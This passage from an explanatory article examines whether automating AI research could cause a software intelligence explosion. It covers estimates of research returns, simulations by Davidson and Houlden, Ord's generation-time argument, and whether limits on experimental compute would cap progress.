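| λ, reduced because experiments also need computing power | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Multiplying the labour by 900 makes progress only eight times as fast, partly because the AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work and partly because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. A simple formula that allows for both gives a speed-up of 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked for an overall figure, and 28 when asked about separate sources of improvement. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easier improvements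 before full automation.

To estimate the ceiling, they started from human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a gain of about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a range of two to six. They added four to ten more for improvements on human learning, such as studying far more material, having better teaching and escaping the brain's physical constraints. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treated each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

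In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. In 41% of the simulations, at least three years of progress took place within four months, and in 12% at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden describe this as an intermediate view, more conservative than Bostrom's 2014 book.

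Most of this speed comes from the initial speed-up rather than from accelerating feedback. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. At the median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and the pace of progress never rises more than about a third above its level just after automation. Three years of AI progress in one year is therefore possible even with r slightly below 1, provided that the initial speed-up is large enough. Ten years in one is harder and requires either an initial speed-up of about 20 that holds for a year, or a high r with a distant ceiling.

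An initial jump is a simplification, since AI will probably take over research gradually. In a variant where the speed-up builds over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. The variant starts earlier, when software is further from its ceiling, so Davidson and Houlden used a higher median r (1.7) and a greater median distance to the ceiling (14 years). The rise therefore doesn't mean that gradual automation is inherently more explosive.

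The most serious criticism of the simulation is that its inputs are largely guesses. For instance, Davidson and Houlden estimate that fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm might yield a factor of 3 to 30, but nothing in the paper rules out 300 or 3,000. The factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden lowered the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. A more distant ceiling would mostly raise the chance of the extreme outcomes. But r might fall long before software nears its ceiling, for example if further improvements require huge experiments, and that would make an explosion smaller.

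Davidson and Houlden make a similar criticism themselves, under the heading "Garbage in, garbage out", and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. In their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue more generally that forecasts of this kind rest on weak data and misspecified models. The 57% is best read as a consequence of the chosen ranges. The finding that a large initial speed-up matters more than having r modestly above 1 is more reliable, because the arithmetic supports it for a wide range of inputs.

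### The time for one trip round the loop

The standard equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers must build an improvement into a new system before that system can do better research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose a system of ability A can add A² to its ability, starting from 1. If it improves continuously at a rate of A² per year, its ability reaches infinity after one year. But if each generation takes a year to build, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. The percentage gain increases each time, but ability is still finite at any given date, because only a limited number of generations can be completed by then and each adds a limited amount.

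To reach infinity, the system has to pass through infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. But generation times that approach zero can still add up to an infinite total. If successive generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a hundred would take 5.2 years and a thousand 7.5, and the total would keep growing without limit.

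Ord's theorem requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains in ability add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow, since adding one point per generation is enough if the generations get shorter quickly enough. Even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If the generation time stops shrinking while each generation still brings the same percentage gain, growth would speed up for a time, settle into an exponential much faster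 than that of human-led research, and then level off near a ceiling.

This objection is strong against infinite growth but weaker against alarmingly fast growth. Even with a minimum of one month per generation, software efficiency could rise 4,096-fold in a year if each generation doubled it. Ord himself says that running the human trajectory ten times as fast, without changing its shape, would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

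Davidson and Houlden considered the time needed for training. In one variant of their simulation, training time must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. The results hardly change, with three years of progress still occurring within one year in 57% of runs, and ten years of progress in 19%. But this variant sets no minimum training time, so it doesn't test what would happen if training could not be shortened any further.

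The argument also limits what a measurement of r can prove, because whether growth heads towards infinity depends on how the system behaves at every future level of ability, and any measurement covers only a small range of those levels. Ord would count a feedback strength above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and one below it as evidence against, but neither as decisive. He suggests that requiring the leading companies to report their current generation times may be good policy.

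### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Developers could test for a different condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, which economists set out in a paper first released in July 2026. It means that AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and studies their risks, introduced the paper in a short note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors. The note explains that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

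The paper itself has the same title. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate software efficiency, A, from AI capability, C. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further software improvements. They measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If Ȧ stands for the amount by which A rises in a year, the condition is

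(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on further ones, including how ideas get harder to find. The product covers the feedback through AI capability. The total must exceed 1 because A's growth rate rises only if a 1% increase in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%.

This condition generalises the r threshold. In the standard model the direct effect is 1 − β, and if capability is only the number of AI researchers, the loop contributes λ. The condition is then 1 − β + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1. The general condition also applies when capability includes skill as well as numbers, and it allows the elasticities to change as AI improves.

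To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it so that the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to software efficiency, and r. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. From past trends, they estimate that r is about 1 and that tripling effective compute adds about seven ECI points.

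Tripling software efficiency raises the ECI by seven points. If r is 1, the next tripling takes three times as much research effort, so for the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain has to roughly triple how much research the company's researchers and AI systems get done. That is about 15% more research for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

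Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per ECI point. The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI multiplied their productivity by four, which works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but is getting stronger. The figure for the latest models could easily be higher than the average since early 2025.

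The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The value of r comes from an estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for software as a whole. That figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would exceed it. But if the engineers' true gain were only twofold, the 9% would fall to about 4%, below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

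### Growth spurts and the wider economy

The condition can hold at first and later fail because of bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes. If training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that stage's compute tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, but no further progress on it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a burst of acceleration that stalls until AI can also improve the other stage. Progress also stalls when an algorithm is close to its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

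Acceleration might also be narrow. Attempts to find better algorithms can be scored clearly, so AI could become extremely good at this without improving nearly as much at work that is harder to check. The feedback loop requires only the skills that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, creating another feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models several research sectors that help one another, and the reinvestment of economic output. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so the returns to software research alone don't have to pass the threshold. In a simple simulation with fully automated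 software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

Ord's objection applies to that date, because the date comes from continuous growth equations, while chip factories and power stations take years to build. The underlying point about money is harder to dismiss. A software feedback loop that would die out on a fixed stock of chips could continue if its revenue paid for more chips, though construction time would probably limit its speed.

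## What the history of research effort shows

Every model in the previous section needs a value for r. Nobody can yet measure it in a company where AI does all the research, so economists estimate it from the past by comparing how fast human research effort grew in a field with how fast that field's technology improved.

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divide research spending by a researcher's wage to get an effective number of researchers, then work out how much growth each researcher sustains. Their most famous result, mentioned earlier, is the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law.

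Each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of transistor numbers, so r was about 5. But progress stayed steady only because the workforce kept growing. If chipmakers had kept their workforce at its 1971 size, they would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014, according to the standard equation with r at 5 and no duplicated effort. By then, each doubling would have taken eight years instead of two.

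Research returns are lower in most fields than in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. Doubling productivity takes 16 times as much cumulative research when r is 0.25, but only about 15% more when r is 5.

Neither number can be compared directly with the threshold of 1. Chips had an r of 5 without an explosion because faster chips did little of the chip designers' work. The threshold also assumes that output is measured by the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. If research ability rose only with the square root of the number of transistors, for example, the relevant r would be 2.5. The relevant estimates therefore come from software, and preferably from AI.

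### Measuring software efficiency

Researchers usually measure software efficiency by finding how much compute each year's best methods need to reach a fixed benchmark score. OpenAI did this for image recognition. Forethought reports that the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The compute needed to run such a system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so running efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

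Language models have improved faster. Epoch AI estimated that their training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar rate for a later period. Matching the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 700 times less compute in 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

Software progress has been much faster or slower on other tasks. OpenAI's rougher analyses found that training efficiency doubled every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though over short periods. A study of algorithms in general found that about half of the families barely improved on large problems over several decades. Because rates vary this much, anyone forecasting AI research has to assume that it will resemble the fast-moving fields.

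Estimates also depend on the method. For image recognition, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI had found 16. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance, whereas Epoch AI's estimate also reflects gains at the larger scales that became affordable during the period.

A fixed score also misses new abilities. If no system in 2019 could do a task, there is no 2019 figure to compare with today's. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation and adding a simple interface. People found it far more useful than the original model, but that improvement is hard to express as a saving in compute.

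### Estimates for chess and AI

The best data on software research come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for more than a decade. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used its records from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each adopted change adds. The Epoch AI researchers converted those points into compute, measured as the extra thinking time the old version would need to play as well as the new one. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

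This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule out an r above 1. The practical difference between an r slightly below 1 and one slightly above it would be small at first. If chess programs did all the work of improving themselves, without duplicated effort, an r of 0.83 would make each doubling take about 15% longer than the one before. An r of 1.12, near the top of the 95% interval, would make each take about 7% less time.

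For other kinds of software, Epoch AI usually had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It started with a broad range of plausible values for r, then narrowed the range to fit that rate and the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. With a single data point, the estimate of r depends heavily on the starting range, and nobody can check how well the equation fits. In their 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill used the same method for three fields of AI and added an estimate for language models.

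| Field | What counts as output | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Output from given labour and capital | 0.25 to 0.32 | |
| Computer chess | Compute for a given playing strength | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Speed of solving a class of optimisation problems | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision, first estimate | Compute to train a system | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
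| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | Compute to train a system | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a game | 1.6 | 0.38 to 2.71 (2025 estimate) |
| Language models | Compute to train a model | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Speed of solving | 3.5 | |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | Computing power per dollar | about 5 | |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval. Nearly all the software estimates are above 1, as is the whole range for language models. This is the strongest direct support for the idea that research feedback could accelerate progress. But Epoch AI gave more weight to chess, for which it had a detailed record, and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

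The figures also differ from the quantity in the model, which is the compute needed to *run* an AI researcher. Those for vision and language models measure training compute, and the one for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a system needs. Savings in training and in running may well go together, but nobody has shown that they respond equally to research effort.

### From past research to automated research

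In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treated these estimates as a starting point. The published figures mainly cover the first and longest stage of training and leave out most of the gains from later training, better prompts and the tools built around a model, which multiply the earlier gains. Eth and Davidson thought that including these gains could as much as double r, and that counting new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for recent AI software was an r between 1 and 4.

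They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of hardware stops growing. In the past, researchers had more chips every year for testing ideas, and could look for methods suited to each new scale of computing, where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Some of the progress the regressions attribute to researchers may therefore have come from the hardware.

Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time to reach the median of 1.2 that they used in their simulations.

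| Step | Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

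The factor of 9/16 comes from the two doubling times for image recognition. If efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, the same research effort produced 9/16 as many doublings.

Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is spread evenly on a log scale, so r is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. On that assumption, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1, which would mean progress accelerates at first.

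Several of the calculation's adjustments are judgements with little data behind them. The first two steps nearly triple r, and the next two cut it by more than half. Even if every adjustment were exactly right, uncertainty in the starting value would leave r anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.4. The 58% is a reasonable summary of what Davidson and Houlden believe, but it is not a measured frequency.

### How much of the progress came from hardware

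Ho and Whitfill's essay shows how much the treatment of hardware matters. Besides counting papers, they took a more direct approach, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In a typical year, software efficiency roughly tripled, or about 1.6 doublings, while OpenAI's staff grew by about 1.2 doublings and its spending on compute by about 1.9.

Counting only staff as research effort gives an r of about 1.3, because software doubled 1.6 times while effort doubled 1.2 times. This treats the extra chips as contributing nothing.

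Ho and Whitfill instead estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and weighted the two inputs to match. With these weights, combined effort grew by about 1.7 doublings a year, and r is slightly below 1. This r measures the return when labour and compute grow together.

In a software intelligence explosion, however, only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of the combined effort, doubling it raises that effort by a third of a doubling, and the effective r falls to about 0.3. The same correction would cut the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6.

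So three defensible readings of the same company's record give 1.3, 1 and 0.3. A value of 0.3 would mean that progress slows quickly after full automation. But that estimate assumes that the share of spending on compute measures how much research depends on compute, and that this dependence stays the same when labour becomes abundant. AI researchers might find ways to learn more from each experiment, or the shortage of compute might hold them back even more than the correction implies. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and the historical growth rates provide almost no evidence about it.

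### What the data can't separate

Research inputs are hard to define. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has fallen enormously, but too many kinds of research had contributed, including work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues quote them as saying they "simply did not know how to construct a research series". Bloom and colleagues published only the cases for which they could match research to results, so these are not a random sample of technologies.

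Research effort is hard to measure in AI too. Counts of papers or their authors are a poor measure of the work of people who train models inside companies and publish little. Ideas also spread between fields. Computer vision research contributed much to "residual connections", the shortcuts that language models rely on to carry information past some of a network's layers. A count of language papers misses that research, and widening the count to all AI papers adds a lot of work that never helped language models.

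A narrow count of researchers usually gives a lower r than a broad one, because a new field starts with few people and its numbers grow faster. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year. Then r is 1 if the narrow count also doubles every year, and 2 if the broad count takes two years to double. Academic researchers have probably grown in number more slowly than the staff of AI companies, so including them would probably raise the estimates based on company data.

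The inputs also tend to grow together. Between 2012 and 2025, AI companies and universities had more researchers, chips, data and money nearly every year. When all the inputs rise smoothly, a regression cannot show which one caused the improvement. Separating their effects would require periods in which staff grew and compute did not, or the reverse, and there have been hardly any in recent AI history.

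Erdil and colleagues describe a simple test that many measures of research effort fail. They compare the standard equation with a version in which effort has no effect and technology merely improves over time. The version that includes effort often fits the data no better. Nobody doubts that research has an effect, so the result means that the records are too short, too smooth or too noisy to show how large the effect is, and elaborate statistics cannot fix this.

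Ho and Whitfill's results give another reason for caution. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the estimates for the three fields of AI and got 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research labour. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, when the gain should be less than double because researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent separately.

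The exponent strongly affects how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues used it to calculate that, after full automation, software progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if nothing else held it back. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years, and software has to become roughly a million times as efficient along the way, instead of a few hundred times. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about timing even if its estimate of r is correct.

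### Estimates from 2026

New work in 2026 has not clearly moved the central estimate of r away from 1. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite values between 1.2 and 1.9, but these are Ho and Whitfill's figures from 2025. They warn that such estimates could be too high because they come from a period of rapid growth in compute. They also list reasons r might be higher, such as improvements made after a model's main training and the possibility that one brilliant researcher can achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

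Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a new estimate of r that tries to fix the mismatch between training and running. Tadepalli starts with the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. That compute has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting hardware improvements. Because this figure rests on a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which gives a combined efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. The staff of the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

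Tadepalli adds a second condition. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough, or the tasks left to humans will slow the research down even as AI researchers become more efficient. Growth in that share is not enough by itself, because if efficiency stands still, a fixed stock of chips supplies the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly the share grows by combining growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete with the distribution of task lengths in a set of software and research tasks. The estimate for this second return is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency improved too slowly.

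Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is the share of simulations that led to an explosion, not the probability of one, and that it depends on the ranges chosen. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training. Accounting for that compute pushed Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The most useful result is that much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency growth. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

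Estimates of that growth now differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list annual gains of 1.5 times for the main training of small models and 2.5 times for frontier models, because some improvements help only at large scale. Older work put the annual gain from the main training at three times. One estimate for all software combined is 3.5 times a year, and the tenfold estimate mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. A LessWrong forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher estimate. It leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, and its author expects this to make the estimate too low.

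Each of these rates leads to a different r when set against the same growth in effort.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort grows 2.4-fold a year | r if effort grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other. For instance, catching up with a capability that another model already has may be much easier than reaching it first. Still, if the tenfold figure and the older figures for effort are right, r is well above 1.

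The older figures for effort may be too low, though, because they leave out the growing amount of research that AI systems do. Higher figures would lower r, and faster progress might then come from more effort rather than better returns. The public data do not show which explanation is right, because no company has published how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

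### Experiments that could replace the regressions

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing records and should run experiments instead. One such experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data by training models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress comes from data. If that is right, r for algorithms alone is lower than it looks, although AI systems could also help produce and filter data.

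Another experiment would give teams of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and record how much each team improves an algorithm. This would break the link between labour and compute that makes the historical data hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and replacing some of the people with AI agents to save money. It would be even cheaper for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The managers would be guessing, but they make such decisions every week.

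A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a few companies can afford to repeat a frontier training run to find out. Small experiments could therefore give a precise value of r that does not apply to frontier research.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. METR (2026) notes that the many past contributions give a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took. By April 2026, the organisers had credited four recent records to AI agents.

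In a July post on the same competition, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the training time would take 69 successive improvements and cost about $170,000. The price will presumably rise as contestants use up the easier ideas, and estimating r requires knowing how fast it rises. In this competition, the chips and the target stay the same from one record to the next, so hardware growth cannot explain the gains.

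## Whether computing power for experiments sets the limit

AI researchers find out whether an idea works mostly by trying it. They train one model with the proposed change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the test on larger models if the result looks good. Each of these training runs uses computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and the other 90% went into experiments.

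If AI systems took over the research, labour would suddenly become abundant without a matching increase in chips. A company might then be unable to test most of its good ideas, unless extra thinking could substitute for experiments.

### How a fixed stock of chips can cap progress

Economists often combine two inputs in a *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* function. For AI research it reads

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

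K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so that research effort is also 1. Labour then grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ρ is −0.5, it approaches 0.5^(−2), or 4. The table gives research effort for other amounts of labour.

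| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the four cases differ by less than a factor of two, which could easily be missed in rough data. With a thousand times the labour, they differ by a factor of 70. Records of companies that grew tenfold are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase.

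The limit also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill assumed that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, and using that share as the weight lowers the limit at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, explains how strong an assumption this is. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about thirty times as fast. Still, that limit would allow a burst in which researchers did in a month what now takes two and a half years.

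### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for a feedback loop that runs on software alone. If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when r, the return to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it explodes when r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

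They then tried to measure σ from what companies buy. A company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ. If σ is 1, it doubles, and the share of the budget spent on each stays the same. If σ is 0, it doesn't change, because neither input can replace the other.

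The 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, the price of compute from chip rental rates, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute was the hardest input to estimate. The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

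Their baseline version, which uses labour and raw compute as inputs, gives a σ of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more of these large experiments.

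Both estimates reflect the same shift in companies' budget shares from wages to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, which is how buyers treat a substitute for labor. But the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute halves in price while the best model needs ten times as much, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Measured by the price of a full-sized experiment, companies devoted more of their budgets to something that was becoming more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

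Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways.

| Data and method | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 deserves more attention than that. It is below the dividing line of 1, so the case for easy substitution depends partly on how one prices a chip. (With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level, so the bottleneck would be a very distant one.)

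The estimate for large experiments has a deeper problem, which is that the number of full-sized experiments never changes, because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio moved. In effect, the result depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. On the other hand, accounting for model size completely changed the baseline version's answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven co-authors a year later, calls the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

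### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson answers the bottleneck argument by arguing that a fixed stock of chips could produce more experimental evidence over time, because experiments would need less computing power and AI researchers would choose them better.

Better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments, because the models that researchers test take less compute to train. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of ρ. Under that assumption, the cap disappears, and the loop explodes if r is above 1, just as it would if compute didn't matter.

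The efficiency of running models and the efficiency of training them may improve at different rates. If the inputs are complements, the slower of the two would limit progress. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, if a company uses its better software to train a more capable model on the same chips, a full-sized test of the next idea still takes as many chips as before. The company could instead keep testing on models of a fixed ability, which would need less compute every year. But it would have to trust that the results carry over to its best model.

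How far results carry over from small models to full-sized ones therefore matters, and Whitfill and Wu call this quantity x. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000, and the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand useful smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu assume x stays constant, but if AI researchers learned to extrapolate from models ten times smaller still, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

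Choosing experiments better would help in a similar way. If one experiment in fifty leads to a lasting improvement, a researcher whose judgement raises that to one in ten gets five times as much progress from the same compute. The historical estimates can't show how much of this to expect, because they treat every researcher as equally skilled. They measure the effect of hiring more people, but an AI workforce might also be faster and more perceptive than any a company could have hired.

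These replies make a low cap on progress less likely, but they don't give a value for ρ. Davidson himself allows for a substantial bottleneck. In his simulations with Houlden, multiplying research labour by 900 makes progress only eight times as fast at the median, not far from the table's figure for ρ = −0.2.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

The argument about small experiments assumes that an idea that works in a small model is worth about as much in a large one. This is true of *scale-independent* gains, such as a change that halves the compute needed to reach a given error at every size. *Scale-dependent* gains grow with training compute, so the same idea might save half the compute in a small experiment and 99% in a frontier model.

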